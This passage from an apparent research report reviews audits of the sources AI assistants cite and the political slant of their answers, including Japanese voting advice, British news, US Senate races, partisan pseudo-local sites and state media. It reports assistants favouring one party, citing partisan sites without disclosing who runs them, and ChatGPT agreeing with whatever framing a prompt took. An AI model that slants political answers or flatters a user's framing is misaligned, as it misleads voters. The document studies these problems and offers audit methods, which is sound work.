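A follow-up by Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Similarity to the texts changed little overall, though it was generally lowest at the least random setting. Qwen2.5 had the highest similarity at every temperature. Telling GPT-4o mini to stay strictly neutral reduced the similarity, more in wording than in meaning. An auditor should therefore keep the temperature and the instructions fixed, and could add an instruction to stay neutral as another condition. The follow-up used the same kind of similarity scores, which the researchers acknowledge may be insufficient without human judges.

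### Truth Social and Perplexity

In August 2025, Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, had just launched a search tool that runs on Perplexity's technology. The news site Axios compared it with Perplexity's public website in *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025). The two tools seemed to differ mainly in their sources. Axios put the same seven questions to both at roughly the same time. Six were about politics, such as whether Trump lost the 2020 election and what happened on 6 January 2021. The seventh was whether the new *Naked Gun* film was any good.

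Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Social's answers. The other sources were Fox Business, the *Washington Times* and the *Epoch Times*. Perplexity's public site cited a wider range that included Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico. The two tools had no sources in common. Chance probably doesn't explain this, since two runs of the same shopping question on ChatGPT's website shared about a quarter of their sites. Perplexity told Axios that its business customers can restrict the sources and that Truth Social would be responsible for any such limit.

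Despite this, Axios found most of the answers generally similar. A reader who saw only the two source lists would probably have expected otherwise.

The comparison is weak evidence that sources don't matter, though. Axios published no scores for the answers, and most of the political questions have settled factual answers, which leave little room for slant. A question about whether to raise the minimum wage would have been a harder test. Truth Social could also have changed the model's instructions, which could have hidden or added to any effect of the sources. Pasting both sets of pages into the same model under the same instructions would remove that doubt.

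### Voting advice in Japan

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, argue the opposite, that sources drove the answers. They asked AI models for voting advice during the week ending with Japan's general election on 8 February 2026. Each prompt described an imaginary voter and asked the model to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties. The voters varied by gender, region and whether they lived in a city or the countryside, and 96% of them also stated a left-wing or right-wing opinion on one of 12 issues.

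This gave 1,100 different voters. Five models, including two versions of Grok with different search tools, answered for every voter on up to seven days, for a total of 36,300 synthetic voters by the paper's count.

Voters' opinions affected the recommendations far more than anything else about them. The models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party to women 0.5 to 7 percentage points less often than to men, while a single opinion could change a party's share of recommendations by 50 to 98 points. When voters stated no opinion, the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party in 0% to 7% of answers. Many left-wing opinions greatly increased that share, as these examples show in percentage points.

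| Voter's opinion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4.1 Fast, web | Grok 4.1 Fast, web and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +88 | +34 | +85 | +98 | +100 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +37 | +54 | +66 | +97 | +98 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +85 | +57 | +67 | +91 | +92 |
| Replace nuclear power | +32 | +75 | +28 | +91 | +67 |
| End the consumption tax on food | +6 | +5 | −7 | −2 | 0 |

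The last row shows that not every left-wing opinion had this effect. The Communist Party also shares each of its left-wing positions with at least one other party, most often the Social Democrats and often the left-wing party Reiwa. The Communist Party had told a newspaper that it neither supported nor opposed closer ties with China, but GPT-5 mini still recommended it 60 points more often to voters who wanted cooperation with China.

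AI voting advice doesn't favour the far left everywhere. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) found that a language model advised Germans to vote for the right-wing AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard calculation based on policy positions did. The model hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two left-wing parties.

#### Akahata and the source explanation

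Miyazaki and Hall trace the Japanese pattern to the web pages the models could read. The Communist Party's website is open to everyone and includes its newspaper, *Akahata*, while major Japanese newspapers try to keep AI crawlers out. The party's site was among the five most cited for four of the five models. For GPT-5 mini and the web-only version of Grok it ranked second, according to the paper's text. (The text and a chart give different numbers of links, so the ranks are safer than the totals.)

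The researchers also tested whether the models misclassified party material as journalism. They had four models label 30 web addresses as news media or public relations. The list held 13 newspapers and broadcasters, 11 party news pages and six decoys, such as a university and a pop group. Each model labelled the list 100 times with search on and 100 times with search off. The models almost always labelled the newspapers and broadcasters correctly. Their labels for party pages varied by page and by model, and some pages were labelled news nearly every time. Turning search on didn't reliably make the labels for party pages more accurate.

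*Akahata* fits neither label well. It prints news reports and signed editorials and calls itself a newspaper, so Miyazaki and Hall accept that labeling it news media is not clearly wrong. The test also didn't measure whether models could tell if a site was independent of a party. A model could label *Akahata* as news and still discount its praise for the Communists, or repeat that praise despite labeling the site as public relations.

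The links also don't show whether the sources influenced the answer or the answer influenced the choice of sources. A model that had already chosen the Communist Party would naturally search for the party and link to its website to explain the choice. Similarly, when answering shopping questions, OpenAI's model often searched for brands that it had recommended in answers given without search.

The models that cited party sites most did not have the largest effects. The last column averages the paper's estimates for all 12 left-wing opinions.

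| Model | Answers with links | Most common main source | Average rise in Communist recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | None in most answers | 29 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | Party sites (42% of answers) | 53 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | Almost no links | 48 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web | 100% | National newspapers (48%) | 60 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web and X | 100% | National newspapers (41%) | 59 points |

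Grok relied mainly on national newspapers, especially the business daily *Nikkei*, yet it recommended the Communists to left-wing voters more often than GPT-5 mini did. Gemini gave only 15 links in about 7,700 answers, too few to support any explanation. Miyazaki and Hall write that the citation patterns don't explain the differences between models.

#### Grok with and without X

The two versions of Grok come closest to testing the effect of sources, because they use the same model and differ only in whether they also search X. When X was included, it became the most cited site. The Communist share of all recommendations fell by 1.0 percentage points and the Liberal Democratic share by 1.4, while Reiwa's share rose by 1.9 and the Social Democrats' by 0.6. Miyazaki and Hall describe this as a modest shift to the left.

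The average changes were small because much larger changes on single issues went in both directions and largely cancelled out. According to the paper's regression tables, when Grok also searched X, the Communist share fell from about 92% to 67% among voters who wanted to replace nuclear power and rose from about 30% to 46% among those who wanted married couples to be free to keep separate surnames. Sources clearly could alter Grok's advice, and an auditor who reported only the overall shares would have missed most of the effect. But the comparison adds X to the sources without removing the Communist Party's pages, so it can't show what effect those pages had.

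#### With search switched off

In a more direct test, reported in the paper's appendix, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment on 11 March on four of the models, with search on and with search off. If the open website had caused the pattern through search, turning search off should have largely removed it. But left-wing opinions still raised Communist recommendations in all four models without search. The effect weakened substantially in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but was as strong or slightly stronger in GPT-4o mini and Grok. Miyazaki and Hall conclude in the appendix that the pattern seems to be "a structural feature of these models", which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim to have traced it to the information environment.

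The researchers also tested four newer models on 17 March. The table gives the rise in Communist recommendations after a left-wing opinion.

| Model | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the same pattern with search but refused 96 of 100 requests without it, so its results with and without search can't be compared. Each figure compares 48 left-wing voters with only four who stated no opinion, so a gap of 20 points between search on and search off could be chance. The newer models' results therefore rule out only a large effect of search.

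Public accounts of the study left out the runs without search. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC) wrote in *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* that the results "are driven by which sources models can access". Hall's own essay, *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, also attributes the pattern to what the models read.

The explanation may still be partly right. In GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, search seems to have strengthened a preference already present in the weights. Open pages could also have shaped the weights, if companies collected more text from *Akahata* than from newspapers that block crawlers. In that case, removing the party's pages from search results would do little to change the answers of a model such as Grok. The models may also simply associate these opinions with the Communists more than with smaller parties that share them.

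An auditor could separate the effects of search from those of the weights by giving every model the same fixed packs of sources. For each issue, one pack would contain Communist Party pages, another Social Democratic pages that take the same position, and a third newspaper reports that cover both parties equally. If the models switched to recommending the Social Democrats with the second pack, the retrieved pages would be driving the recommendations. If they kept recommending the Communists whichever pack they read, the preference would come from the weights.

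## What audits of deployed assistants have found

Since late 2025, think tanks, newsrooms, university researchers and rating companies have audited the sources of assistants in everyday use. Most counted the outlets an assistant cited, and only a few also judged whether its answers leaned to one side. Unlike the Japanese study of voting advice, none of these audits tested whether changing what an assistant could read would change its answers. They can therefore reveal slant in the sources or the answers, but can't show that slanted sources caused slanted answers.

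### Britain and the missing BBC

In October and November 2025 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Tobitt reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the queries, which covered celebrities and sport as well as politics. Google produced an overview for only 61 of them, so the audit covered 361 answers containing more than 2,500 links. The researchers switched off personalisation, counted only links in the answer text, and counted repeated links once.

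IPPR's press release *Revealed* (2026) gives the percentage of answers that cited an outlet at least once, whereas Tobitt gives the outlet's percentage of all citations to news publishers.

| Tool | Most cited outlet | Share of answers citing it | Share of news citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | *Guardian* | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | *Guardian* | 53% | 37% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
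| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

The *Guardian* appeared in slightly more of ChatGPT's answers than Gemini's, but with 100 answers from each, the difference could easily be chance. It made up a much larger share of Gemini's news citations, which would happen if Gemini cited fewer news pages per answer. The share of answers shows how often users will see the *Guardian*, while the share of news citations is the one to use for measuring concentration. News outlets supplied only 40% of all citations across the four tools and government sites 23%, so the *Guardian* may have received about a tenth of all ChatGPT's citations.

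In 100 answers each, ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most popular and most trusted news source, partly because the BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers. The true citation rate for each tool is very unlikely to be above 4%. The press release's headline also says that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, a right-leaning broadcaster, than on the BBC. ChatGPT cited GB News in three answers and the BBC in none, which is too few to establish a difference.

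ChatGPT's citations were also politically lopsided. The *Telegraph* appeared in 4% of its answers, GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. At most 8% of answers cited any of these four right-leaning outlets, while 58% cited the left-leaning *Guardian*. Reuters, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times* were the next most cited. To measure how far the list leans, an auditor would still need a leaning score for every outlet and separate figures for political queries. The counts also describe only the sources, and an answer about a football transfer can link to the *Guardian* without having any political slant.

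IPPR has its own politics. It describes its work as "progressive change" and says it supplied many of the Labour government's flagship policies. It led with the missing BBC, and it recommends payments to publishers and a BBC-led AI news service. The Media Research Center, the conservative group that monitors Apple News, would probably have led with the *Guardian*, based on the same counts. IPPR's choice of baseline matters more than which finding it led with. It compared the tools with Britain's most popular outlets, and by that standard the lack of BBC pages is a serious gap, but it has no obvious left-right direction.

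### Thirty-five Senate races

For their Senate study, Miyazaki and Thompson collected more than 15,750 answers between 17 October and 3 November 2026, about five a day from each model for each race. They asked a single question, which did not specify whether the voter needed polls, policies or directions to a polling station.

The most-cited news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. These differences help explain why most pairs of models had so few sources in common, but the small overlap doesn't prove that the models relied on different reporting. If GPT cited an agency report on the Associated Press site and Claude cited the same report republished on Yahoo, a comparison of web addresses would find no overlap.

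Party material reached voters openly in this study, mainly through GPT's many citations of candidates' own websites, which Claude almost never cited. A campaign site is openly partisan, but it is a good source for what a candidate promises. It can still tilt an answer if only one candidate's site appears, or if one candidate publishes detailed plans and the other publishes almost none. An audit of a Senate race should therefore count citations to each candidate's site separately. A score for the political leaning of news outlets would miss these sites. It would also miss Kalshi, a market where people bet on election results, which some of the models cited more often than any site that averages polls.

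Other projects recorded what assistants told voters. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* tracks consumer AI products daily and has gathered 274,931 answers. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) followed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in six races over two months. The four assistants agreed on health care but differed on prices, and Grok leaned Republican.

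The newspaper Grok cited most in the Senate study was the *New York Times*, which AllSides and other raters place left of centre. An auditor who used this to infer the lean of Grok's answers would have guessed the wrong direction. The Senate study and the project that measured the lean of the answers used different questions, and a model's most-cited newspaper may supply only a small part of its sources. But the mismatch is consistent with the experiments in which models wrote differently when given the same pages.

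### Campaign sites that look like local papers

Some political groups run websites that resemble small-town newspapers. Two examples in Alaska are *The Alaska Independent*, owned by American Independent Media, and *The Alaska Navigator*, owned by the Republican-aligned group One Nation. The *Juneau Independent*, a real local news outlet, identified the owners and had to explain that it had no connection with *The Alaska Independent*.

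#### NewsGuard's test

NewsGuard's analysts tested whether chatbots cite partisan news sites and published the results in *POLITICO* in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers, of which 48.2% cited at least one partisan site. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the answer itself. Only one answer disclosed that a site it cited was partisan.

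The rate was 70.8% for ChatGPT, 54.2% for Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 41.7% for Gemini, 37.5% for Meta AI and 29.2% for Grok. Each percentage is based on 24 answers, so its margin of error is around 20 points. ChatGPT probably cites such sites more often than Grok, but the sample is too small to rank the chatbots in between.

The 48.2% rate also applies to NewsGuard's prompts, not to election questions in general. NewsGuard built its test around 12 known sites, so its prompts presumably concerned races and topics those sites covered. A voter who asks how to register in Ohio is much less likely to get an answer that cites such a site. The test shows that when one of these sites has published something relevant, chatbots often cite it and almost never disclose who runs it.

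Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although the test included six of each. The two figures add up to the total of 48.2%, so apparently no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. The chatbots leaned heavily left compared with an equal split, but they might have leaned much less, or not at all, relative to the articles available. Checking this requires a count of what each network published.

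NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. *POLITICO* published the analysts' work without repeating the test. Another auditor could repeat the test fairly easily, since it needs only 24 prompts and a list of 12 sites.

#### NPR's test

NPR, the American public radio network, started with 37 connected websites that the security firm VisionHeight had found promoting mostly Democratic candidates. All of them dated from 15 September 2026, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. Ten looked like local news sites, and each of these promoted one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. NPR couldn't establish who ran the sites.

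Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes the test that followed, in which NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, 17 of which cited a site posing as a local news outlet and two of which cited one of the network's state-level sites. Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven questions. The sites also did not appear on Google's first page of results or in its AI Overviews.

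The date of the test may have helped Google. In early October, VisionHeight had seen at least one of the sites on Google's first results page, above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google told NPR that it had detected a breach of its policies in that case and acted on it. The sites may therefore have been absent two or three weeks later because Google had corrected the problem, and an audit at the start of the month might have found a smaller gap between the companies.

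NPR also asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and credited him with the most detailed published plan. Its source was the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. To a reader, this would have looked like a local newspaper's judgment of the candidates.

NPR's repeated queries are a reason for caution about attributing the praise to the site. After OpenAI responded to its questions, NPR ran a query five more times. ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time but described McCann's plan as the most detailed in only some of the answers. McCann may also have published the most detailed plan, in which case the model could have reached that verdict from his campaign website. To test whether the *Beacon* affected the verdict, an auditor would give the model the same pages with and without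 the *Beacon* and compare many answers.

NPR's test concerned a network that mostly supports Democrats, so its result doesn't show that ChatGPT prefers Democratic sites to Republican ones. NewsGuard's test is better evidence on that point because it included both sides. NPR's result is more useful for showing how quickly ChatGPT can start citing new sites, since these were about five weeks old when it cited them. Sites that new would probably have no score for political leaning, so an audit that dropped unscored sites would have left them out.

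### State-controlled media

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank in Washington, checked whether assistants' sources included foreign governments' outlets. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions between China and Taiwan (Siskind 2026, *AI-Amplified Narratives*). They asked each question in one neutral and two loaded forms, and ended every prompt with an instruction to cite sources. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the responses.

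The definition of "state-aligned" has a large effect on that figure. The foundation's experts classified every outlet by hand. They left out the BBC because it has editorial freedom, and they included Al Jazeera because Qatar's government provides most of its money and members of the ruling family run it. Al Jazeera appeared 52% of the time. If both percentages use the same denominator, only 5% of the responses cited a state-aligned outlet but not Al Jazeera. Classifying Al Jazeera as independent would lower the total, though probably not below a fifth. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, appeared for 37% of the questions about Gaza, and the Chinese Communist Party's *China Daily* for 20% of those about Taiwan.

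The denominator is unclear. If each of the three models answered 180 questions, there were about 540 answers, and 52% of them is 281. But the memo reports only 228 citations of Al Jazeera. The 52% may be the share of questions for which at least one model cited the network. If the foundation calculated the 57% in the same way, the share of individual answers with a state-aligned source would be lower than 57%.

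Loaded wording changed which sources the models cited less than one might expect. They cited Al Jazeera in answering 70% of neutral questions about Gaza and 65% of those worded in Israel's favour. They cited *China Daily* as often for questions worded in Taiwan's favour as for Taiwan questions overall.

Siskind also compares some citations with Google search results. Claude cited Pravda, a network of sites that republishes Russian government material, for a question about casualties in Ukraine. Google's first 100 results for the same question included no Pravda pages. This difference is limited evidence of an unusual problem, because assistants often retrieve pages outside Google's top results, as Chen and Koudas found.

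While the foundation was collecting answers, a ceasefire began in Gaza, OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and Claude started to refer to "general knowledge" for some prompts instead of citing pages. The memo acknowledges these problems and suggests that future studies finish within two weeks.

#### Propaganda in the sources and in the answers

The memo reports that answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited. In one, ChatGPT stated that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to an Al Jazeera headline that gave 70% and another site that gave 81%. The 70% refers to no-go zones and the 81% also includes areas under displacement orders, so the figures measure different things, although the memo treats the gap as a factual conflict. ChatGPT gave the most cautious figure, and a reader who followed the links would have found stronger claims.

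For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard examined how chatbots and search engines answered queries based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly rebutted the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

The two studies can both be right. A chatbot can cite a Russian outlet for what Russia claims and then explain why the claim is false, or cite a state agency for an ordinary fact, such as the date of a summit. The studies also asked different questions. Journalists and fact-checkers may already have answered a known falsehood, so a chatbot that searches for it will often find a rebuttal. A chatbot asked for the latest casualty figures has no such rebuttal to find. A low rate of repeated falsehoods therefore doesn't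 rule out slant in answers to open questions, where a state outlet can influence emphasis without saying anything false.

### Forum AI's scores for sources and neutrality

In *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, scored both the sources and the neutrality of 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The 3,136 prompts covered politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer questions. The company used AI judges that it had adjusted to match a bipartisan group of experts.

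About 15% of the answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. For foreign policy questions, the share was 35% overall, 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. Some answers cited these outlets on questions that had little to do with the outlets' home countries. Claude cited China's *Global Times* when asked what form of government the United States has, and ChatGPT cited the Russian outlet RT on why the American left criticises Donald Trump.

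Almost a quarter of the answers failed the neutrality check. The direction varied by chatbot:

| Chatbot | Direction of most failures | Ratio to the other side | On election prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Left | 16 to 1 | 92% left |
| Claude | Left | 13 to 1 | 100% left |
| Gemini | Left | 5 to 1 | 90% left |
| Grok | Right | 4 to 1 | 76% right |

These figures are shares of the failures, not of all answers. Claude's 100% means that all of its politically slanted failures on election prompts leaned left.

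ChatGPT and Grok cited state-controlled media most on foreign policy, yet their neutrality failures leaned in opposite directions. Good sources also didn't guarantee accurate answers. Claude had the best average source quality of the four assistants, but 41% of its answers contained a false claim, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's. The comparison can't show how much the sources affected each model's lean, because the models differed in many other ways.

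Paired prompts about voter identification laws, one describing them as protecting democracy and the other as threatening it, revealed two different faults. Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT agreed with whichever view was in the prompt, which is not neutral but does not favor one side. Claude and Gemini engaged with both framings without endorsing either.

The judges agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, which is high but still allows a substantial error in the failure rate. If the judges misclassified 14% of neutral answers and 14% of slanted ones, an observed failure rate of 24% would correspond to a true rate of about 14%, by the same correction as for text classifiers. This is only an illustration, because the actual errors may not be symmetrical. Random errors couldn't produce a ratio of 16 to 1, but judges that placed the political centre too far to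 the right could inflate it.

The study became known for finding that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time, as Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports. Nearly 36% of answers had a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or source selection. The 90% figure can't be used to measure political slant because it doesn't separate bias from source selection, and an even-handed answer could fail because of a single poor citation.

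Commercial sites present a risk unrelated to governments or parties. Over 45% of the answers cited at least one site run by a business such as a retailer, an investment bank or a consulting firm. Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, which sells ammunition, when asked about liberals' views on gun regulation. Better answers used polls by Pew and Gallup. Ratings of news outlets' political leaning would usually not cover Ammo.com, although its owner has an obvious interest in gun regulation.

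### Canadian journalism with links but no names

Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, studied how assistants use Canadian journalism. They took 140 articles published in February 2026 by seven outlets and asked four smaller models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about each one, with web search on. They collected the 560 answers through developer interfaces. They measured credit to news outlets, not political leaning, but their results are relevant to what users can learn about an answer's sources.

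Of the answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini linked to Canadian sites most often (69%) but named a Canadian source least often (2%), while ChatGPT linked least often (29%) and named a Canadian source most often (54%). An auditor who counted links would conclude that Gemini tells users more about its sources, although users who don't click would learn more from ChatGPT. Each model named the outlet that had published the original article in at most 16% of answers. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74% to 97% of answers.

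An assistant may also cite a website other than the one that did the reporting. The models reproduced at least some of an article's distinctive content in 64% of answers about paywalled articles and 70% of those about free ones. In most cases they had probably found the same story elsewhere, so an audit of the cited websites could miss the newsroom that produced it. The researchers used Claude, one of the systems they tested, extensively in the study, including to code the answers. They report that they reviewed and verified the work themselves.

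The audit ranks the outlets that models named as sources with web search switched off. CBC News, the public broadcaster, received 238 of the 761 mentions. Grok produced 95% of the mentions, so the ranking mostly reflects what one company's models had learned in training, and it doesn't belong in a table of retrieved or cited sources.

### Comparing the results

The audits asked different things and calculated their percentages in different ways.

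| Audit | Questions | Answers | What the main percentages count |
|---|---|---|---|
| British news | 100 machine-written news queries | 361 | News citations, or answers that cite an outlet |
| Senate races | One open question per race | Over 15,750 | Citations, by type of site |
| NewsGuard's local sites | Prompts involving 12 known sites | 168 | Answers with at least one such site |
| NPR's House and local races | 37 questions | 37 from ChatGPT | Answers with at least one site from one network |
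| Foreign conflicts | About 180, neutral and loaded | Perhaps 540 | Responses with at least one state-aligned outlet |
| Forum AI | 3,136 prompts on many subjects | 12,542 | Answers with at least one state-controlled outlet, or with a neutrality failure |
| Canadian journalism | Topics of 140 articles | 560 | Answers that link to or name a Canadian outlet |

Across these audits, assistants tend to favour particular outlets, but which outlets they favour changes with the questions. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most in Yang's pooled data from spring 2025, the *Guardian* in answers to British news queries and the Associated Press in answers about Senate races. Gemini favoured the *Guardian* in Britain and PBS in the Senate study. Auditors who report an assistant's dominant source should therefore also report the country, the subject and the month.

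These percentages don't support a ranking of dangers. NewsGuard's 48% for partisan local sites and Forum AI's 15% for state-controlled media aren't comparable, because NewsGuard chose prompts that involved the sites it was looking for, while Forum AI asked about many subjects on which foreign media had little relevant coverage. The two figures for state media on foreign affairs, 57% and 35%, may differ because of Al Jazeera, which isn't among Forum AI's published examples of state-controlled outlets. Those examples are Chinese, Russian and Iranian.

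Counting answers with at least one source of a given kind creates another problem, because the share rises as answers cite more sources. If 5% of an assistant's citations go to state-controlled outlets, and each citation is independent of the others, the share of answers with at least one such citation is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of citations per answer.

| Citations per answer | Answers with at least one state-controlled source |
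|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 9 | 37% |
| 27 | 75% |
| 37 | 85% |

The last two rows use ChatGPT's average number of citations in *Sources of Truth*, first without and then with a request to list its sources. An instruction like the one in the foundation's prompts could raise the percentage by ten points without changing the mix of sources. Citations in the same answer resemble each other, so the real percentages would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of citations. Auditors can avoid the problem by also reporting the share of citations and the average number of citations per answer.

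## Finding the cause of a tilt and correcting it

An assistant's sources can lean to one side for several reasons. Publishers may block its crawlers, its maker may have licensed some outlets and not others, or the operator may have restricted the sites it searches. Its search system may rank one side's pages higher, or its model may cite certain outlets disproportionately. These causes act at different steps between the question and the citation, so an auditor can narrow down the cause by measuring the lean after each step.

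The table continues the invented example of an assistant whose news citations are 24% left-leaning and 1% right-leaning.

| Set of news pages | Left | Right | Left minus right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published on the question | 28% | 15% | 13 points | |
| Open to the assistant | 26% | 16% | 10 points | −3 |
| Retrieved | 27% | 7% | 20 points | +10 |
| Cited | 24% | 1% | 23 points | +3 |

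The lean grows most, by 10 points, between the pages the assistant could have read and those its search returned. The model's choice of links added just 3 points, though someone who saw only the citations might have blamed that choice for the lean. The model may still be responsible for part of the 10-point increase, because it writes the search queries. To find out, the auditor can write neutral queries, run them through the same search, and see how much of the increase remains.

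### Crawler blocks and paywalls

A publisher can use a public file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Crawlers can ignore this file, so some sites also refuse to send pages to programs that identify themselves as AI crawlers. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reliable with 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reliable ones shut out at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reliable sites was 23% in September 2023.

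Some of these blocks don't affect search. OpenAI, for example, uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training text and another, ChatGPT-User, to open pages when a user asks a question. About 53% of the reliable sites excluded GPTBot and 45% excluded ChatGPT-User. The two groups differed less in outright refusals, with about a quarter of each refusing a program that identified itself as ClaudeBot, an Anthropic crawler.

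The study doesn't compare left-leaning with right-leaning outlets, and its reliable group excludes sites that the raters place firmly on the left or right. But raters give right-leaning outlets lower reliability scores on average, so blocks by reliable sites should leave an assistant with relatively more right-leaning pages. *Wired* reported in January 2024 that nearly 90% of leading American news outlets blocked AI crawlers, while the main right-wing outlets mostly did not. Blocks therefore probably don't explain the left lean in Yang's data, and may have made it smaller.

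Blocks can still explain why a particular outlet is missing. The *New York Times* and CNN blocked GPTBot in August 2023. In Yang's data from spring 2025, both were among the ten news outlets Perplexity's models cited most, but neither was in OpenAI's top 20. This only suggests that the blocks mattered, because the two companies' systems differ in other ways and the *Times* was also suing OpenAI. An auditor can get better evidence by saving outlets' robots.txt files regularly. When an outlet adds or removes a block, the auditor can compare the change in its share of citations with the change for similar outlets that kept their rules the same.

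Auditors can also check whether the tilt depends on search by switching search off. Most of the models gave similar voting advice in Japan without it. The available sources had looked like an obvious cause, because the Communist Party's website was open to AI search and newspapers were closed to it. In June 2025 the Japanese newspaper publishers' association had objected to AI companies' use of articles without permission.

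The direct correction is for publishers to let search crawlers in, even if they continue to block training crawlers, but they may lose readers to the assistant's summaries. Opening a paywalled site may also change less than expected, because assistants often find the same story elsewhere, as the Canadian audit showed.

### Licences

AI companies have signed agreements with many publishers, and a licensed outlet might receive more citations because the assistant can read all its articles or because the company promised to display them. Yang's table of most-cited outlets allows a rough check. Eleven of OpenAI's top 20 belong to publishers that had announced agreements with the company by the time users asked their questions: the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time*, *El País*, *AS*, *The Atlantic*, TechRadar, *Le Monde*, the *Guardian* and Business Insider. They received 39%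 of the news citations from OpenAI's models. Their share was at most 12% for Google's models and 9% for Perplexity's, counting each outlet missing from those companies' top 20 as if it had only just missed the list.

The gap is large, but a licensing agreement seems neither necessary nor sufficient for frequent citation. Reuters, OpenAI's most cited outlet, had announced no agreement with the company. News Corp had signed one in May 2024, but neither the *Wall Street Journal* nor the *New York Post* was among the 20 most cited outlets. The British audit found that Gemini cited the *Guardian* almost as often as ChatGPT did, although the newspaper's agreement was with OpenAI. OpenAI may also have sought agreements with outlets that its models already cited often.

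An auditor can estimate the effect of a licensing agreement by comparing the change in a newspaper's citations after it signs with the change at similar unlicensed newspapers. Suppose the newspaper's share of an assistant's news citations rises from 2% to 6% in the three months after it signs, while the average share of the unlicensed newspapers rises from 2% to 3%. The estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points. The comparison matters because a software update or a big story could have raised all these newspapers' shares. The estimate will be too high if the licensed newspaper took some of its extra citations from the comparison group.

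If licences raise citations, the political mix of a company's partners affects the political mix of the sources its assistant cites. NewsBusters counted far more agreements with left-leaning publishers than with right-leaning ones. A company could sign more right-leaning partners, or keep its commercial agreements from influencing the ranking. Signing more partners costs money and still favours publishers large enough to negotiate. Neither remedy has a published before-and-after test of the kind described here.

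### Allow-lists

The operator of an assistant can also limit its sources directly. Perplexity's developer interface has a domain filter that accepts a list of sites either to search or to exclude. A business that builds a search tool on Perplexity can therefore limit it to selected outlets, which may be why Truth Social's tool cited so few.

An auditor who suspects an allow-list can ask many questions about topics the usual outlets rarely cover, such as a local road closure or a chess result. If the tool cites the same few sites or finds nothing, an allow-list is the likely reason. The auditor can then enter the suspected sites in the filter of the ordinary developer interface and repeat the political questions there. Sources similar to those the tool cited would support this explanation, although the operator may have changed other settings too.

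Allow-lists can be useful to a school or a hospital, which may want only sites that its staff have checked, but a short list guarantees concentration. With N permitted sites, the HHI can't fall below 10,000/N, so a tool limited to four sites has an HHI of at least 2,500 even if it uses them equally. The easiest correction is to show users the list. Adding outlets from the other side would reduce the lean, but an operator with a political purpose has no reason to do so.

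### Search ranking

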